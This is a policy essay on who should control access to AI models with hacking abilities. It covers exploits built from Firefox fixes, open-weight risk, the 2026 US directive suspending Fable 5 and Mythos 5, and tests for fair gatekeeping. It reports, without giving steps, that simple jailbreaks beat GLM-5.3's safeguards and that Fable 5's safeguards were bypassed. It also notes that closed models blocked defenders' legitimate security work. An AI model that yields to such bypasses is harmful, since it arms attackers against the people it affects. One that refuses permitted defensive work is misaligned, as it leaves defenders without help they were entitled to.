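Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave an AI model, GLM-5.3, Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, for about $1,000 in computing costs each. Setting up the experiment cost over $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported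 it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed.

So even after hundreds of repairs in the spring, Firefox had a serious flaw that an open model could find in the autumn. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the model needed less than two days. Keeping source code closed offers only limited protection against attacks built from repairs. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 21 sets of repairs to the core of Windows into full attacks without seeing the source code.

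A restriction can do harm if the most dangerous attackers already have an equivalent model. Suppose a restriction holds repairs to 20 a month for five months because few defenders have access, after which everyone gets the model and repairs rise to 100 a month. If attackers had nothing similar during those five months, total exposure is 4,050 flaw-months, compared with 5,000 if everyone had received the model at the start. If a hostile government had its own version from the beginning, the five slow months add another 4,750, for a total of 8,800. A supplier that restricts a model is therefore relying on being ahead of the most dangerous attackers, and it may have no way to check whether it is.

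### Why biology is different

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user, but a virus able to cause a pandemic would remain a threat until someone developed a vaccine or treatment, manufactured it and got it to most of the world. Other defences, such as closing the gaps in DNA screening, are also slow, as the delays to the US screening policy show.

A five-month lead would end long before most of this work was done. Restricting biological capabilities is still worthwhile, but only if the restriction lasts for years, so an open-weight release matters more. Nobody knows whether open models trail closed ones by the same few months in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. Developers of open models can filter dangerous biology out of the training data, which is much harder for hacking.

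### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience is their main approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, and they compare it with nonproliferation in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat it, while resilience depends on many separate defences that work wherever the attack comes from.

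Kapoor and Narayanan's argument begins with the short gap between closed and open models. They argue that if withholding a model delays attackers by only a few months, preparing for the day attackers get it is more urgent. Governments that want a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, license releases and perhaps limit where researchers can work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, and object that such rules put the burden on companies and ordinary users instead of the people who cause harm. The US government has so far stopped well short of these measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House's framework for reviewing new models leaves released open models alone.

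Kapoor and Narayanan find a precedent in computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

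Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to extend bug bounties beyond technology companies. For biology, they support better DNA screening and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They accept that giving defenders early access could help in the short run, so they disagree with Anthropic's head-start argument less than the two labels suggest. Both positions depend on defenders fixing weaknesses quickly, and Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals would move more organisations from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

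The harder problem is that resilience may not happen, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a government can restrict a company with a single order. A flawed restriction may therefore protect people better than a good resilience programme that Congress never funds. They answer that a country which relies on restriction and neglects its defences will suffer more when the restriction fails. That seems right for hacking, where restrictions usually fail within months. It is less convincing for biology, where resilience takes longer to build and even a partial delay could prevent an irreversible disaster.

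According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desktop computer.

### Marginal risk and the benefits of open models

People who defend open-weight releases often judge them by their *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A new model adds little danger, however capable it is, if it helps hackers no more than one they can already download.

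OpenAI used a version of this test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web access, and on hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "high" danger level for biology. Testing the retrained model was more demanding than testing the released one because it accounted for changes attackers might make.

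But the comparison can mislead if the other model is closed. OpenAI can refuse an o3 user's requests or close the account, but it can't do either to someone who runs gpt-oss at home. Z.ai found GLM-5.3 weaker than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for real flaws, so by capability alone it added nothing new. But in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques 64% to 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. So GLM-5.3 could be a large improvement on anything previously available to a criminal without vetted access.

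Repeated use of the test also lets risk build up. Suppose each of ten releases adds 5% to the danger from the one before. Each increase looks minor next to what people could already download, but together they raise the danger by 63%. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date instead of with the latest release, but it would then have to withhold things its competitors had already published.

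Open models also bring benefits that restricted access can't easily match. Organisations can run them privately, so no confidential data reaches the developer, and can adapt them to their own systems without the risk that someone later withdraws the model. Some safety research requires the weights. Defenders sometimes need an open model because safeguards on closed models block their work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after leading American models blocked its requests. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity.

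Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face had the staff to use an open model during an emergency, while a small hospital may get no benefit from the model and face better-equipped attackers.

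### Releases that nobody can recall

A developer that restricts a model can still publish its weights later, but it can't recall the copies once it has published them. It also can't monitor the people who use those copies, ban them or improve the safeguards, and users can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Published models often refuse little even without retraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few but complied when AISI repeated the request.

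A bad release can thus do lasting harm, but that doesn't show that harm is likely. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of disaster. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry must change how it works.

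The evidence since August can't show what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Glasswing partners had spent more than four months repairing important software. If there has been less damage than people feared, that head start may be part of the reason. Vulnerability disclosures also don't show how much harm attackers did, since many come from defenders who found the flaws first. There is some evidence of misuse. For example, researchers at the company Dream say attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But two or three months is too short to judge what people will do with a model that will remain available indefinitely.

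### Uranium and encryption software

Control over nuclear materials slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, more than 80 years after the first test, even though physicists in many more understand how the weapons work. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of this to enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They also stress that control has required decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and even military confrontation. Some countries may have gone without nuclear weapons mainly because an ally promised to protect them, not because they couldn't get the materials.

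By contrast, US courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back most of the restrictions placed on encryption in the 1990s. The government had feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a way for it to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the code for one encryption method on T-shirts. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

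| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a copy |
| Cost of copying | Every weapon needs its own material | Almost nothing | Almost nothing once the weights are out |
| Time for others to develop it | Years, in plants that are hard to hide | Short, because the mathematics was public | About five months in hacking |
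| Demand from legitimate users | Small for weapons-grade material | Very large | Very large |

A developer can decide who uses an AI model while it stays on the developer's servers, much as a government can guard its uranium. Once the model's weights are public, it spreads like encryption software, and the developer can no longer control who uses it. Both superpowers also supported nuclear weapons controls, whereas Chinese companies now publish the kind of model that American companies restrict.

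After control of encryption failed, its spread made computers safer because encryption mainly protects its users. The spread of a hacking model may not have the same effect, because the model helps attackers as well as defenders, and the result depends on which of them acts faster.

Live pathogens and synthetic DNA are physical inputs to biological weapons, as uranium is to nuclear weapons, so controls on these materials may last longer than controls on AI advice. But viruses, unlike uranium, can reproduce, so someone with one live sample and the skill to grow it can make as much more as they want.

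## Who decides who gets access

Until June 2026, companies alone decided who could use the most capable American hacking models. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI wrote the entry rules for its own programme. That June, the US government began to take part in these decisions, first by asking companies to cooperate and ten days later by issuing an order.

### Executive Order 14409

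President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other *trusted partners*, the organisations that the developer and the government would choose together for early access. The 30-day limit was a compromise. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm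 BGR.

The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out for legislators the gaps in a voluntary scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The directive of 12 June

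Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

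The two sides disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On his account, the directive was a reluctant last resort. A source close to Anthropic denied to FOX Business that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials had first called without any details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, and that recalling models for such weaknesses would essentially stop all new releases.

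On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

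In return, Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work with them, and computing power for their tests. Anthropic agreed to these terms after an 18-day shutdown, and they go considerably further than the executive order, which had only invited developers to share their models.

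### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

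Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

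Both grounds depend on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked power over remote use.

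Export rules don't treat every chance of copying as a release of technology. They exclude a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This weakens a reply that the Commerce Department could make, that a model's answers carry some of the technology abroad because rivals can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

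Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument for the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as technology. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's safeguards couldn't reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

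The second ground also fits the directive poorly, because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the directive covered citizens of every country except the United States. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to concerns about foreign military intelligence, but they call it unprecedented to use those concerns to justify a worldwide restriction.

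On 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the directive, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself and that is-informed letters don't need other departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026).

### Checking nationality

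A company that wants to exclude foreign nationals has to know its users' citizenship and sometimes their immigration status. An internet address gives at best a rough location, so the company can't use it to tell an American in Paris from a French person in Paris. A passport isn't always enough either, because export rules don't count a foreign citizen with permanent residence in the United States as a foreign national.

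Many requests also reach a model without anyone logging in to the developer's website. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, mentions internal company tools and autonomous agents that send prompts and code to a model automatically. Suppose an American software firm has built Fable 5 into its programmers' coding tool, and one of the 200 programmers is a Canadian on a work visa. Anthropic sees requests from one corporate account. To obey the directive, it would have to rely on the firm to find every such employee and block their requests, and no company could arrange that with all its corporate customers in an evening.

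The directive would have barred a British hospital's security team from using Fable 5 while allowing an American criminal to use it. Rozenshtein notes that it could also have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The best defence of a nationality rule is that it is aimed at foreign governments rather than the intentions of individual users. Anonymous sources cited by The Next Web suggested that officials feared a China-linked group would use the weakness in Fable 5 to gain Mythos's abilities. If that was the concern, a rule limited to particular countries would have matched the danger better than one that also excluded Canadians. But a well-funded group could get around either rule by borrowing an American's account.

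### GPT-5.6, Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials had to approve each partner individually. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch.

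In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if the government chooses the early users without formally approving the launch, though the distinction may make little practical difference to a developer waiting to sell its model.

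That week the administration also launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for reports of software flaws that the June order had called for. According to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the clearinghouse collects reports from many industries, reduces duplicate scanning and tells defenders what to fix first. This could help with the slow repairs that have limited the value of Project Glasswing. SecurityWeek notes that the White House hasn't named the companies or AI models involved or explained how it ranks the flaws.

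The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials went through it with more than ten American technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the framework's review leaves out open-weight models. It therefore doesn't cover powerful Chinese models such as GLM-5.3.

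Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. By then, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, but there is no means of enforcing these promises. The commitments cover how companies control their models but don't specify who may use them. The government's role in choosing users has nevertheless grown, because it now helps review applications for the top tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

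### Companies, governments and independent bodies

A developer knows its model better than anyone, sees how customers use it and can close an account the same day. But it also sells access, so it has a reason to favour the customers who pay most. CNBC noted that developers had often included major customers among their early partners.

A government can consider people who will never be customers of an AI developer. It has secret intelligence about attackers, and it can apply one rule to every developer, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Voters can also remove it. Executive Order 14409 shows what a government might do differently from a company. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

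Critics of government control doubt that officials would use the power sparingly. All software, including every AI model, has flaws that need fixing, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* questions whether the US government should be able to shut down a model whenever someone reports a flaw. The government's supporters can answer that few software flaws give the public a tool for breaking into other people's systems. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

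An independent body would have less reason to favour large customers or political allies. 高 describes a proposal by Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, for an organisation that industry would support and the federal government would oversee. It would verify voluntary safety audits of leading models. Such a body could also check how companies choose their users. But if AI companies paid for it, it might hesitate to criticise them. Its staff would also need security clearances to understand some of the risks.

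An international body could treat American and allied hospitals alike and prevent developers from moving to whichever country had the loosest rules. It would be hard to create, because the United States and China would both have to accept its decisions. It also could not control access to a model whose weights were already public.

A legislature could decide which capabilities to restrict and what applicants must prove, developers could check applicants and watch for misuse, and an independent panel could hear complaints. This division looks better than giving one body every role, because developers would do the work they do best without having the final say on their own decisions.

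### Favouritism

When the criteria for access are secret, the people who grant it can easily favor their allies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported such a decision, but the public might not find out if one were made.

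Critics also suspect that the government singled out Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, publicly celebrated the June directive. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

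Administration officials gave FOX Business a different explanation, saying that Anthropic hadn't taken their concerns seriously enough and could have avoided the controls by cooperating more. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so a grudge against Anthropic is less likely to be the whole explanation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The known facts don't establish the government's motives, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether it treated the two companies alike.

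### Advantages for large companies

More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy helps the largest developers, who have seen the rules, while smaller ones have to guess. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

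Companies that use AI face a similar problem, because a trusted partner can repair its systems before a model becomes public and may also get a head start in building products with it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", though outsiders didn't understand how to get it.

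The reasons for hand-picking Glasswing's first partners are also reasonable grounds for starting with large organisations. The framework's exemption for open-weight models also spares many small developers the cost of a government review. These points justify an order of priority, but not hiding it from the companies that come last.

### Allies and other foreign users

When Commerce relaxed the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June, it restored access to a set of American organisations first. Glasswing also had foreign members, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access when the other controls ended. Defenders in allied countries therefore lost a tool because of their location, while they were supposed to be finding flaws before attackers did.

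The shutdown strengthened calls abroad for "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country controls itself. Kohli (2026) makes this argument for India in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, noting that businesses around the world had built their work on a model that became unavailable overnight. A country that wants sovereign AI quickly may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which would leave the US government with less influence over who uses AI than it had before.

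In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis warns against reading the directive as a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe. It may have been a response to a real security concern or a badly judged one, and it affected Americans too. The directive's short duration and the worldwide return of Fable 5 support this view. But a European hospital planning its defences also has to consider what Washington could do next time, whatever it intended in June. According to Conner, it is also unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

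### Free speech

Export rules generally exempt widely distributed software, and American sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay connects both exemptions to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The customer who sued over the directive argues that the sanctions exemption should protect Fable 5 and its answers.

The Center for American Progress worries that a government able to delay a release in secret could also demand changes to the model's answers about politics, and that the developer might agree so it can start selling the model.

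The government can reply that an agent breaking into a server is acting rather than speaking, and that limiting this ability leaves people free to discuss hacking. That defence works well for a narrow rule against a model writing exploits for unverified users, but poorly for the June directive, which covered every use of Fable 5, including translating a letter or summarising a court judgment.

### Power for those who keep access

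Restricting a capability means fewer people could misuse it, but it gives those who keep it an advantage over everyone else. The developer always keeps access. Under the June order, the government can also get a covered model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum issued three days later directs officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

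The NSA is in an especially delicate position because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it uses a new model for a month and finds 300 serious flaws in common software, then reports 290 for repair and keeps 10 for spying. The public is safer than it would be without the model, but is still exposed to 10 flaws that the government knows about and another country may also find.

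Supporters of government access would answer that a country can't defend itself well if its adversaries have a better model than its own agencies do. They can also point to Gold Eagle, whose stated purpose is to get flaws repaired. This is persuasive if the government reports most of the flaws it finds, but Gold Eagle publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether it does. Collecting data on so many unrepaired flaws in one place is also dangerous, and the Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold such data.

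Competition limits this advantage in hacking, where open-weight models have recently caught up within about five months. The advantage would last much longer if nobody else could reproduce the capability, so the case for outside supervision is strongest where restricting access works best.

### How other countries handle access

The European Union regulates developers more than users. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act doesn't provide for officials to choose a model's first customers.

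Britain's AISI tests leading models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release. The British and American governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Evidently, a government can review a model before release and still change its mind later.

China controls chatbots more tightly within its borders. Companies must register public services with the authorities before launch and verify users' real identities. These rules mainly control content, and they haven't stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, which people in other countries can download anonymously.

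In an article for Lawfare, Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition, as they think China and European states do. With public rules for all developers, companies would at least know what to expect. But those rules alone wouldn't settle the harder question of which hospital or security firm should get a restricted model first.

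### Five tests of a gatekeeper

The objections suggest what people should be able to demand from whoever controls access:

- **Published criteria**, so that applicants know what to provide and outsiders can notice favouritism.
- **Reasons** for each refusal or shutdown, so that the people affected can correct a mistake.
- **An appeal** to someone other than the person who made the decision.
- **Time limits**, both for deciding an application and for keeping a restriction in force.
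- **An outside audit**, because some evidence has to stay secret and somebody independent should still see it.

The government could publish the criteria that make a model "covered" while keeping its hacking exercises classified, just as driving examiners tell learners what skills the test covers without revealing the route.

The table applies the tests to the June directive, the August framework and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which sorts security professionals into three tiers of access.

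| Test | June directive | August framework | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None; the threshold is classified | Yes, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter; officials explained themselves later | Unknown | Applicants can compare their evidence with the criteria |
| Appeal | A lawsuit, or negotiation | Unknown; the order itself creates no enforceable rights | A new application after seven days |
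| Time limits | No announced end date; lasted 18 days | Up to 30 days for the government's early access | Review targets for two tiers, none for the top one |
| Outside audit | No review by other departments | Unknown | The government helps review top-tier applications |

The directive does worst, but it was an emergency measure, and a government that believes attackers are about to use a dangerous tool can't hold a public consultation first. It can still explain its decision soon afterwards and let the order expire unless a court or independent panel renews it. If the June controls had expired after 14 days by default, Commerce would have had to defend them to a court or panel on 26 June. Instead it negotiated with the company in private, using what Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

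The framework is harder to judge because it may contain safeguards that the public hasn't seen. Its only known time limit is the order's 30-day cap on the government's early access. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else gets it.

Anthropic's programme does best on criteria. It does worst on independence, because an applicant who thinks Anthropic has made a mistake can appeal only to Anthropic. Government involvement at the top tier adds a second gatekeeper with its own interests, but not an audit. An outside reviewer could examine a random sample of approvals and refusals each year and publish how often similar applicants got different decisions.

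### Bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act (reportedly a bipartisan House bill) and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give Congress a larger role in these decisions. The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts to fix some of the current system's problems. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would meet several of the tests that the June directive failed.

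The leading developers want federal rules too, but they disagree about what the rules should say. According to 高, OpenAI wants one national standard to replace differing state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would keep the state laws unless Congress passed an equally strong law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by outsiders two days before the directive. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open models improve competition and security. Each position suits the business of the company that holds it, so legislators have reason to be cautious about all of them.

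Some members of Congress have complained that the administration makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Kessler told the House committee in July that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path.

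President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and Duball described Congress as deadlocked. Without a new law, a developer that receives another such letter can negotiate, as Anthropic did to restore access to its models, or challenge the letter in court, though its customers may lose access while the court decides.
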